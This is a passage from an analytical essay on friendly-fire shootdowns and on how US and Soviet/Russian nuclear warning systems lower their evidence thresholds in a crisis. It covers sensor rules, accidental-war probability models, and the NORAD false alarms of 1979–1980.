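Other details come from the press and from Iran. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on three sources familiar with initial accounts, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three jets with three missiles. Rogoway finds this credible because the crews survived and the visible damage to one jet suggests a small warhead. The term "air defences" in the official statement could also include fighters. But Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, calls the single-fighter report uncorroborated. The Iranian F-5 pilots said on state television in June that their low-level raid on an American camp had confused the Kuwaitis. They had an obvious reason to claim this, though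 the American statement confirms that Iranian aircraft took part in the attacks.

The latest case is an American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Two days later Central Command gave the military's first public explanation, according to Pitas and Lang (2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Its preliminary assessment was that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iran's Revolutionary Guards had launched several drones and missiles at ships and American forces. Slayton (2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*) notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. An unnamed official told Toropin (2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*) that American forces had fired on it. The full investigation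 continues. The Pentagon has replaced the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

| | Danger at the time | Evidence for the shot | Who decided | What was automated | How the error emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 752 | Retaliation expected | Wrong bearing, no reply from command | Operator, without permission | Display of the track's direction | Iran's admission three days later |
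| Gettysburg | Houthi missiles and drones | "Unknown" label, faulty IFF | Captain | Tracking and identification aids | Radio call and friendly symbols, within minutes |
| Flight 8243 | Ukrainian drones | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Damage to the wreck; Putin's statement nine months later |
| Kuwait | Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones | Unclear | Kuwaiti forces; one pilot, according to the press | Unclear | Kuwait's acknowledgement within about a day |
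| Hormuz | Iranian drones and missiles | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Preliminary finding two days later |

### Why a list of accidents cannot settle the question

All five incidents happened under a serious threat, but that would probably be true even if high alert had no effect on anyone's judgement, because launchers in a depot cannot hit airliners and fighters on a training flight may carry no live missiles. The list shows only what share of mistaken shootdowns happened on high alert. To know whether high alert makes mistakes more likely, we would need to know how often crews fire at harmless aircraft at each alert level.

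Even then, the effects of the alert would be mixed with those of the danger that prompted it. A statistician could try to adjust for incoming missiles, friendly air traffic, jamming, fatigue and overloaded radios, but would first have to decide which of these the alert caused. The enemy launches the missiles, so leaving them out of the analysis would make the alert look more harmful than it is. In Tehran, though, the alert probably caused the overload on the radio links, so adjusting for the overload would hide part of the alert's harm.

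The five incidents also do not all count equally. If one Kuwaiti pilot shot down three F-15Es because of a single mistaken belief, the three losses are closer to one error than to three.

Armed forces seldom publish how many times a crew could have made a mistake, and the substitutes for that number are misleading. Around the time of the shootdown, Gettysburg's strike group destroyed four Houthi weapons while the cruiser fired at two friendly jets, so a third of the known targets were friendly. Air Force Times also reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The two friendly jets equal less than 1% of that total. Neither figure measures how likely a crew was to fire at a friendly aircraft within range, and neither does the 18% figure for Patriot in 2003.

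Fox and Van Themsche say that eight other aircraft left Tehran safely after Iran's missile strike and before Flight 752, which seems to give a better count. One shootdown in nine departures is 11%, but that exaggerates the risk, because we are counting only because the ninth flight was shot down, and we stop the count there. The eight safe departures are also weak evidence that the risk was low. If each flight had faced a 31% chance of being shot down, all eight would have escaped about one time in twenty.

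Most errors that crews avoid leave no public record. We only know that Gettysburg targeted a third F/A-18 because investigators were already studying the shots at the other two. If the crew had fired at none of the three, the night would probably have been considered an uneventful success.

### Evidence pointing the other way

Most crews on high alert do not shoot down friendly aircraft. A Navy official told TWZ that more than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting in the region. Gettysburg is the only one known to have shot down an American jet, though nobody knows how many others came close.

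Mistaken attacks also happen away from active combat. In May 2020, an Iranian warship hit an Iranian support vessel during an exercise, killing 19 sailors (Abraham, 2026, *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft*). In April 1994, American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after failures of command, communication, coordination and identification. The pilots were patrolling a no-fly zone three years after the Gulf War, so they were armed and expected that hostile aircraft might appear, but they were not under attack. These cases show that poor coordination can be enough to cause a mistaken attack, though they do not show that high alert is harmless.

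Poor coordination also played a large part in Tehran and aboard Gettysburg. The Iranian operator was not allowed to fire, but he had a missile ready and believed that an attack was coming. When he got no answer on the radio, he fired anyway. A comparison based only on written rules would classify his authority as narrow, even though it was wider in practice.

### A comparison that could separate the rule from the danger

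The clearest test would be a simulator experiment. Researchers would show trained crews the same ambiguous tracks and randomly vary whether the crews had been warned of an attack and whether they needed permission to fire. By holding one factor constant while varying the other, they could separate the effect of expecting an attack from the effect of having authority to fire. They should record how each crew classified a track as well as whether it fired, since a permission rule might prevent shots without improving identification.

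The experiment would need many trials because mistaken shots are rare. If crews fired at 2% of harmless tracks under one rule and 6% under the other, researchers would need roughly 370 harmless tracks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They would need more if each crew judged many tracks, because decisions by the same crew tend to be similar. Crews in a simulator would also not believe that a missile may be about to kill them.

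Data from real operations would include the effects of fear, if armed forces kept and shared the right records. For example, a commander might change one battery from weapons free to weapons tight during a week of steady attacks, while a neighbouring battery stays at weapons free. If both batteries faced similar traffic and attacks, analysts could compare the changes in their rates of mistaken shots to separate the effect of the order from that of the week's conditions. The Air Force's ban on Patriot fire in 2003 was a sudden change of this kind, but it covered all the batteries at once, so there was no unchanged battery for comparison.

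Such a comparison would need logs of every track the crews examined, including those they let pass. It would also have to count missed attacks, because a battery can avoid shooting down friendly aircraft by not firing at all. Rogoway reports that Iranian drones got through Kuwait's defences around the time of the F-15E losses, and that one of them hit a base and killed six Americans.

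## How nuclear warning systems accept less evidence in a crisis

American nuclear warning officers normally needed two different kinds of sensor to agree before they told the president with high confidence that missiles were coming. According to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, one kind was enough once intelligence pointed to war. The president still had to decide whether to launch, but could receive an equally confident warning on weaker evidence. As far as anyone outside government knows, no American president has ever received a high-confidence warning, so there are no mistaken launches to study, as there are mistaken shots in air defence. Researchers rely instead on procedures, insiders' accounts and mathematical models.

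### The three conferences

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate on an investigation of several false warnings, describes how the American system worked. Infrared satellites detected the heat of burning rocket motors, and ground radars tracked missiles in flight. The data went to four command posts. The main one was NORAD, the joint American and Canadian headquarters for air and space defence. The others were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

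When a sensor reported something that might be a missile, the duty officers at these posts conferred. If they could not dismiss the report, more senior people joined them.

| Conference | What led to it | Who took part | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | A possible launch, or a change to a sensor that might produce odd data | Duty officers at the four command posts | Check the data until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat |
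| Threat assessment | NORAD's commander saw a possible threat | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Order steps to help forces survive, such as preparing bombers and airborne command posts for take-off |
| Missile attack | The threat persisted | All senior personnel, including the president | Put the decision to retaliate before the president |

Some preparations began outside these conferences. In 1980 SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of an attack. Acting on weaker evidence made sense for bombers because, unlike missiles, they can turn back after take-off. A government planning paper from about 1960 expressed doubt that the United States should ever launch missiles solely on information from a warning system (in National Security Archive, 2019).

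NORAD's commander also had to state his confidence in the warning. Marsh (1985) explains in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a naval officer's master's thesis, that high confidence required confirmation from more than one family of sensors. With only one family reporting, his confidence was low. Barrett and colleagues place the second sensor's confirmation before the threat assessment conference, whereas Marsh thought the commander could call that conference as soon as the ground station receiving the data agreed with his own display.

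Marsh's timings show how much waiting for a second sensor delayed a decision. A satellite report took about two minutes, and the computers needed another half-minute to evaluate it. Radar might confirm the launch three to seven minutes later, or 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after the missile was launched. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Allowing half a minute for NORAD's assessment and three minutes to send and carry out a launch order, Marsh calculated that the president would have about 17 to 21 minutes to decide. Against a submarine-launched missile with a twelve-minute flight, he would have three minutes at most and possibly none. If the launch order took six minutes, which Marsh considered more realistic, he would have no time to decide.

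### Why two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology requires agreement between two sensors that rely on different physical effects. Sunlight reflected from a cloud may register as a rocket flame on an infrared satellite, but it produces no radar echo. Radars can also produce false alarms that an infrared satellite would not. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

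Suppose two sensors each have a 0.001 chance of falsely reporting an attack on a given occasion, and their errors are independent. The chance that both are wrong is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.999², or about two in a thousand. Accepting a report from either sensor therefore produces about 2,000 times as many false alarms as requiring both. It also catches more real attacks. If each sensor independently detects 95% of them, accepting either report catches 99.75%, while requiring both catches 90.25%.

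| Rule | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.75% |
| Either sensor is enough | About 2 in 1,000 | 0.25% |

In the 1970s, analysts at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas called the chance of two different warning systems raising matching false alarms "infinitesimal". That is true only if nothing can deceive both systems at once. In his RAND paper, Barrett points out that dual phenomenology (requiring two different types of sensor to agree) gives no protection against a fault in the computers or communications that carry the sensors' data. A harmless rocket launch may also appear on both sensors. If such a shared cause arises once in 10,000 occasions, the false-alarm rate when both sensors must report is about 1 in 10,000 instead of one in a million, and accepting a report from either sensor produces only about 21 times as many false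 alarms. The benefit of a second sensor therefore depends heavily on how rare shared failures are.

### When intelligence counted as a sensor

Strategic warning is intelligence that an attack is likely, such as signs that the other side is dispersing its forces. Tactical warning comes from sensors and indicates that an attack has begun. Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, says that NORAD "in effect assigned equal weight" to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two of the three justified high confidence.

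On a calm day, intelligence gave no indication of an attack, so both sensors had to report one. In a crisis, intelligence already supplied one of the two required indications, so only one sensor had to report an attack. With the invented figures above, the chance of a false high-confidence warning would rise from one in a million to about two in a thousand. Officers would be following the same two-out-of-three procedure in both cases, and the increase would not require a change in orders or a misread screen.

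Giving intelligence the same weight as a sensor was a strong assumption. A sensor that detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm one time in 1,000 is 950 times as likely to report an attack when there is one as when there is not. Equal weight therefore assumes that a crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by 950. If the odds on an ordinary day are one in a million, reports from two sensors raise the probability of an attack to about 47%. One sensor report in a crisis would also raise it to about 47% if the crisis had multiplied the odds by 950, but to just under 1% if it had multiplied them by ten. NORAD would report high confidence in either case.

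A sensor could also contribute to the warning by failing. Blair writes that NORAD worried that saboteurs might be behind an unexplained outage, and that in a nuclear crisis it took this threat seriously enough to count an outage as a positive indication of attack. Under the two-out-of-three rule, NORAD could therefore reach high confidence without any sensor having detected a missile. An attacker would want to blind the warning system first, but equipment fails far more often than anyone sabotages it. If each sensor in the example also had a 1% chance of an unexplained outage, and officers counted every one, the chance of a false indication from at least one sensor would rise from 0.2% to about 2.2%.

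Much of this section relies on Blair's account. He was a launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and later wrote a study of nuclear command that the Pentagon classified so highly that it remains impossible to locate. He was well placed to know the procedures, but outsiders cannot check his account against the original documents. Marsh's thesis neither supports nor contradicts his account because it considers only peacetime conditions.

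### Launch under attack and launch on warning

Two policies for launching missiles before the enemy's missiles arrive also differ in how many kinds of sensor must report an attack. In launch under attack, a country fires after two kinds agree, while in launch on warning it fires after only one kind reports. Many officials used the terms interchangeably, and during the Cold War the Joint Chiefs defined both as launching between the detection of an attack and the first impact.

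Either policy would get missiles out of their silos before an attacker could destroy them. Harold Brown, later secretary of defence, argued in the early 1970s that being able to launch on unambiguous warning would make a Soviet strike on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". The objection was that the warning might be wrong. In 1969 a White House analyst, Lawrence Lynn, reported that half the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, although he expected a new satellite to produce only about one false alarm a year. Paul Nitze, a prominent hawk, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Blair says the standard of evidence fell in such crises.

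The American war plan included a launch-under-attack option for land-based missiles from October 1979, and planners later added bombers and submarines. Missile crews had prepared for rapid launch well before then, and Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times in the early 1970s. These options and drills do not show what a president would have done, and officials deliberately kept this uncertain. A directive signed by President Reagan said the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but must leave Soviet planners very unsure how it would respond.

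The system probably could not have carried out the policy either. A 1981 Pentagon report considered an attack beginning with submarine-launched missiles, in which commanders would have 3.5 minutes before the first strikes on their communications. Raising the alert level could make American missiles and crews ready sooner, but it could not lengthen the incoming missiles' flight time. Even with American forces already on high alert, the report found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, obtain a decision and send out the order.

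### Soviet and Russian practice

Barrett and colleagues quote a book edited by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, that describes the closest Soviet and Russian counterpart. According to the book, leaders in a crisis would probably move the control system from "regular combat duty to combat mode". A satellite report might then matter less than usual in activating Kazbek, the system that carries the leaders' orders. A missile-attack signal could also be based on radar data alone, though in that case the criteria for identifying a target might be stricter and the tracking time longer.

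Stricter criteria could recover part of the lost protection. If they cut the radar's false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, relying on radar alone would produce about one-twentieth as many false alarms as accepting an alarm from either sensor at its ordinary setting. It would still produce about 100 times as many as requiring both sensors to agree, and the longer tracking would leave less time to decide.

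According to the same book, Russian doctrine would allow leaders in a crisis to consider a first strike if an enemy attacked key parts of the warning or command system. NORAD similarly treated the loss of a sensor as a danger sign, but the Russian doctrine refers specifically to an attack, so officers would still have to determine whether an attack had caused an unexplained failure.

Historians know less about Soviet launch policy than about American policy. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet leaders at first considered their warning systems too poor to support a quick launch. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the systems improved, but Podvig has argued that the Soviet Union had no such posture. President Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia now plans to strike back on warning, but they leave unclear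 how many kinds of sensor must first detect an attack.

Dual phenomenology also requires two working networks. According to Barrett, Russia had only one operating early-warning satellite in November 2015. It has since launched a newer type, Tundra. Podvig told the journalist Shipler (2022) that these satellites "appear" able to look down and detect launches against the Earth's surface, but the physicist Theodore Postol disagrees about the state of the technology. If the satellites work poorly, Russian commanders may have to rely on radar alone, even if nobody has decided to relax the rule.

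### What the United States does now

The best recent evidence on American procedures is an instruction that U.S. Strategic Command issued in 2011 and later released in part. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) cautions that a newer version may have replaced it. The instruction keeps dual phenomenology for warning of a missile attack on North America. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in a war zone, it prioritizes speed and accepts more false reports. Hayes sees this as a deliberate choice, since a false report in a war zone may send troops to shelter unnecessarily, while one at the national level could contribute to nuclear war.

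One rule in the instruction does change explicitly with the threat. In peacetime, an operator in the war-zone warning system must take two separate actions to send a missile warning, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The second action guards against sending a warning by accident, but it adds no evidence about the missile. This is a clear case of authority that depends on the threat, though the stakes are fairly modest because the rule controls a message, not a weapon.

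The regional and national warning systems share satellites and ground stations, which could make an error more serious. Hayes fears that an error in a regional war could now spread within minutes to a centralised national system. During the Cold War, some specialists were reassured by the looser links between regional commands, which might have stopped such an error from spreading. It is not publicly known whether intelligence can still substitute for sensor data at the national level.

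### Authority handed down in advance

The procedures above work only if the president is alive and officers can reach him. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower approved secret instructions for when they could not reach him. These let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies, including a nuclear attack on the United States that left no time or means to contact him. This arrangement, called predelegation, was meant to prevent an attacker from escaping retaliation by killing the president or cutting his communications.

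Officials at the time expected ordinary checks to stop as an attack came closer. In 1958 the State Department official Robert Fearey considered when Washington could consult Britain before launching. He thought there "might be time" to discuss whether a warning was accurate if sensors reported an attack, but that there would be no consultation once bombs were falling.

Predelegation reduces the number of people who must agree, but it does not necessarily reduce the evidence they need. According to Blair, commanders with predelegated authority had to wait for confirmation of an attack, though not for evidence of massive destruction. Strategic Air Command called this delayed response "launch under attack." But a commander who has lost contact with the president has probably also lost other sources of information, including people who might tell him the warning was false.

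The Carter administration faced the same problem when it studied launch under attack in 1978. Pentagon analysts wrote that confidence in the policy would require a way to pass authority quickly to a "properly briefed and survivable figure" if communications with the president failed. They also wrote that the president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but that policy should not force him to decide that quickly.

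### Perimeter

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to ensure retaliation after an American strike had killed the Soviet leadership. Accounts differ on the details, but in Barrett's outline, leaders would normally keep the system off and enable it in a crisis. Its sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions, including flashes of light, radioactivity, seismic shocks and sudden changes in air pressure. If they detected an explosion and the links to the national leadership failed, the system would treat this as evidence of a nuclear attack.

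A few people in an underground bunker would make the final decision. If they chose to retaliate, they would launch special command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. Perimeter was therefore semi-automatic in the sense used for Patriot, because somebody had to approve the launch. But the crew would have little information from outside the system. Blair was uneasy that Perimeter left launch orders to so few people with so much automation.

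Perimeter widened authority in a crisis but required stronger evidence than launch on warning does, since a nuclear weapon had to explode first. Blair and some others have argued that this could make it safer than launch on warning. A leader who trusts Perimeter to retaliate after his death has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Barrett suggests that the system's most important audience may have been Soviet generals, who might otherwise have pressed for a pre-emptive attack or launch on warning. That would explain why Moscow kept the system secret, even though it could have deterred Washington only if Washington had known about it.

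The weakness is that a single event could satisfy both conditions. A terrorist bomb near Moscow might set off the sensors and cut the bunker's links to the leadership at the same time. Barrett also considers asteroids, which explode somewhere on Earth with the energy of at least 20 kilotons of TNT about once a year. If they arrive at random, one that large would explode within 100 kilometres of Moscow only about once in 16,000 years, and the leadership's communications would also have to fail while Perimeter was on. Asteroids therefore seem a much smaller concern than a nuclear explosion caused by a third party, or a cyberattack on communications during a confusing crisis.

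Western analysts still disagree about how far the Soviet Union put Perimeter into service. Blair believed the Soviets had developed the procedures but only partly deployed them, while others think deployment went further. The National Security Archive says the system may have been operational as late as the early 1990s, and that only Russian declassification can clarify its later development. If Russia still has Perimeter and leaves it on in calm periods, it would carry some risk of a mistaken launch even then.

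### Models of accidental war

Several researchers have tried to calculate how much these rules matter. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared launch on warning, launch under attack and two slower policies, one of which waits for impact. For each policy, they showed how to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that a failure or an attack would leave the United States unable to respond. Their method included the steps for authorising a launch and a very crude estimate of how many weapons would survive. It is useful mainly because it accounts for both errors, since a policy of never responding would eliminate accidental retaliation but also remove the deterrent.

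Marsh estimated the expected wait for an accidental war involving the United States under each policy. The serious false alarms of 1978 to 1980 averaged about one a year over the period she considered. If the president retaliated on a low-confidence warning, the expected wait under launch on warning was therefore at least one year. Under launch under attack, an accidental war required a second false alarm to begin within 27 minutes of the first, so that both persisted for at least three minutes. If alarms arrive independently once a year, the chance of this after any given alarm is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.000051. The expected wait is therefore more than 19,467 years.

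The longer figure depends on the sensors failing independently, which they would not do if a computer fault affected both. The shorter figure depends on a president being willing to start a nuclear war in peacetime over one uncertain report. Neither is a realistic forecast, although Marsh was surely right that the second sensor greatly reduces the danger from a fault in the first.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded that leaders in a crisis would have almost no time to distinguish a false alarm from an attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and saw evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced into it. They estimated from NORAD's data that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. The chance of war would be lower, because a leader might still refuse to launch. Marsh had criticised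 an earlier model by Crissey and Sennott for assuming that retaliation follows automatically when staff take too long to resolve an alarm.

Barrett and colleagues included the leader's decision and the chance that a crisis occurs. They used a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. In calm periods, a mistaken launch requires a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, promotion of that alarm to a missile attack conference, and a decision to launch. In a crisis, a report that would normally get no further than a missile display conference can also lead to a mistaken launch if staff cannot resolve it before leaders run out of time. Barrett and colleagues added this path partly because of Blair's account of how NORAD treated sensor outages. The tree also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that resembles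 an attack by the other country, but this contributed much less to the risk.

They calculated the yearly rate of mistaken launches by multiplying along each path and adding the paths together:

x = (x₁ × p₁₁ × p₁₂ × …) + (x₂ × p₂₁ × p₂₂ × …) + …

Here x₁ is the number of false alarms of the first type each year, and p₁₁, p₁₂ and so on are the probabilities of the other conditions on its path. If x is the yearly rate of mistaken launches, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−xt). For example, one serious alarm a year, a 5% chance of promotion and a one-in-three chance of launch would give a rate of 0.017, or about a 1.7% chance in a year.

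For the reports that matter only in a crisis, the key probability is that staff will not resolve the alarm before time runs out. Barrett and colleagues calculate this as e^(−w/y), where w is the decision time and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. Their most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. The table gives their most likely decision times in minutes, with the range in brackets. The last column applies the formula to the most likely time under launch on warning.

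| Who sees which attack | Two kinds of sensor | One kind of sensor | Alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, intercontinental missile | 11 (2–20) | 16 (9–23) | 1% |
| Russia, submarine missile | About 0 (0–1) | About 0 (0–1) | Nearly all |
| United States, intercontinental missile | 15.25 (8–22.5) | 20.25 (15–25.5) | 0.3% |
| United States, submarine missile | About 0 (0–2.5) | 3.25 (0–5.5) | 40% |

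Launch on warning gives leaders more time to decide because they do not wait for the second sensor. The extra time helps staff resolve an alarm, so the looser rule reduces risk in one respect. This makes no difference to Russia in the submarine case, where there is hardly any time under either rule.

In their June 2013 preprint, Barrett and colleagues made two estimates of the annual probability of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. One includes mistaken launches in calm periods, and the other includes only those in crises.

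| Version | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch possible in calm or crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Launch possible only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are so wide that the averages are not very informative by themselves. History does not narrow them much, because even a constant risk of 2% a year would leave a 47% chance of no such war in the 37 years the model covers. Comparing crisis with calm is more informative. Barrett and colleagues assume that a crisis most likely begins about once in 50 years and lasts 13 to 30 days. With their inputs, the two countries spend on average only about 14 hours a year in crisis, but crises account for roughly half of the mean risk, so an hour of crisis in the model is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

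This is not evidence that lower standards of proof cause wars, because Barrett and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the looser rule. They assumed that both countries move to launch on warning in a crisis. They varied the false-alarm rate and the possibility of a launch in calm periods, but did not run a crisis under the stricter rule. Their inputs do allow a rough estimate of how many more dangerous alarms the looser rule creates. American records give an average of about 0.9 serious alarms and 143 lesser ones a year. If 0.3% of the lesser alarms remain unresolved, counting them raises the number of dangerous alarms by only about half. If 40% remain unresolved, as in the American submarine case, the number rises about 67-fold. On these figures, the looser rule adds the most dangerous alarms when leaders have the least time to resolve them.

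The model also leaves out many of the effects a crisis might have. It assumes that false alarms occur at the same rate in calm and crisis, and that neither side's behaviour affects the chance of a crisis. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, later set out 14 interrelated scenarios, some of which begin with a conventional war or a crisis, but listing more scenarios does not supply the missing data.

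The largest gap concerns the decision to launch. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, notes that engineers use this method to estimate the risk of catastrophes that have not yet happened, but sees significant challenges in applying it to nuclear deterrence. Barrett and colleagues found one seemingly relevant case in calm conditions, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. From that case, their formula gives an average launch probability of one-third. For crises they found no cases, so they treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely, which gives an average of one-half. The crisis figure is therefore higher only because they had no peaceful outcome to lower it. No past case rules out the possibility that leaders in a crisis would launch one time in 100, which would make the crisis part of the mean estimate 50 times smaller.

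## False missile warnings in the United States, 1962 to 1980

American warning officers convened 3,850 missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, about seven a day. Hart and Goldwater classed 3,703 of them as routine, meaning that a sensor had detected something harmless or had been moved or reconfigured. The other 147, about one every four days, dealt with possible threats to North America. In the same period, officers held four threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior commanders, and no missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president.

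The counts leave out false information sent by NORAD's own computers or communications equipment. NORAD estimated that this happened two or three times a year, but it kept no record of these faults before June 1980. Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with errors inside NORAD's computer system, when no sensor had detected anything.

| Threat assessment conference | What was really happening | What exposed the error |
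|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | An old rocket body was falling out of orbit | No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted impact time was passing |
| 9 November 1979 | Test data had reached live displays | Satellites and radars detected nothing |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet forces were firing submarine missiles in training | The missiles landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip was altering messages | Satellites and radars detected nothing |

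William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, listened to the October conference by telephone. One of three West Coast radars had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. The phrase probably meant only that the equipment was working, since NORAD reported its confidence in the system separately from its judgement of the threat. According to Odom, the procedure technically required the Pentagon duty officer to bring in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered doing so, but saw that no second radar had confirmed the track and decided against it.

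The March 1980 missiles were real, so a second kind of sensor would only have confirmed them. It was unclear where they were going, because the computer's range of possible impact points for one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that Strategic Air Command (SAC) changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began, and that the president's emergency command aircraft started rolling as it opened. The conference ended five minutes later.

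Officials disagreed on how common such alarms were. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter there had been seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976, and that NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them. Three months later, Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, reported that a computer mistake at a radar had set off a seven-minute threat assessment conference, the third that year. Either false alarms had suddenly become more frequent or the two men were counting different things.

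### Test data on live screens, 9 November 1979

NORAD was testing new software on the computers it used for real warnings. Its officers had asked for a separate test machine, but according to the National Security Archive, their superiors refused for lack of funds. On 9 November a simulated mass attack passed from the test into the live warning system and appeared at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon.

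NORAD never confirmed newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, its commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The fullest account of the response is a memo from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and its staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed a problem within a minute, because they received some satellite and radar data directly, and those sensors were working normally and detecting no missiles. Inconsistencies also emerged at NORAD after about a minute. The Pentagon's duty director convened a threat assessment conference, which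 rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

Even in that short time, ten fighters took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada, and the emergency command aircraft left Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, without the president or the defence secretary. Brown acknowledged mistakes and ordered a review of the procedures for launching both kinds of aircraft.

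The accounts conflict on several points. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes, not six, to judge that no attack was under way. The figures may differ because one measures the time to the conference's conclusion and the other the time to NORAD's formal assessment. The National Security Archive says the screens showed 1,400 missiles, which could be consistent with Brown's figure if most were land-based.

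The accounts conflict more seriously over whether nuclear forces were put on alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had the official reports, but he also wanted to reassure the president. If SAC's duty officer already had his June 1980 instruction to alert the bomber crews on any indication of attack, the crews probably left their barracks.

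Brown also told Carter that the same thing could not happen again, because nobody would be able to connect the test computer to the main system without first telling everyone concerned. Test data entered the warning system twice more within four months. On 5 March 1980 a computer at a new radar site registered a simulated missile as a real one. The next day an operator in Australia, acting on a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that both errors led only to missile display conferences and that no forces reacted.

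The data from the 6 March test caused no reaction mainly because people expected it. NORAD had told all participants 72 hours in advance, and before the test it switched on warning lights and opened a voice line between the command posts. The fault was much like the one in November, but this time people thought first of a simulated attack.

### The chip and the bombers, 3 June 1980

NORAD's computers constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the machine that prepared them began randomly replacing zeros with 2s, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, points out that the messages lacked the standard checks that would have detected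 such an error.

On 28 May the screen at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the one at the reserve command post in Maryland showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation. Six days later the fault returned and lasted about half an hour.

In 2023, Pavel Podvig reconstructed the events of 3 June 1980 on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, from documents that often give different times. He took many of his times from a NORAD paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). The table follows his reconstruction, and all times are early morning, Washington time.

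| Time | False display | What NORAD reported | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | No sign of a launch, in a call from SAC | Emergency command aircraft prepared for take-off |
| 02:27 | SAC: submarine missiles | – | SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to start engines |
| 02:28–02:29 | SAC's screen cleared | All clear: no sensor had detected anything | SAC crews shut down engines but stayed aboard; emergency aircraft held on the ground |
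| 02:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | – | – |
| 02:37–02:39 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | – | Pentagon convened a missile display conference |
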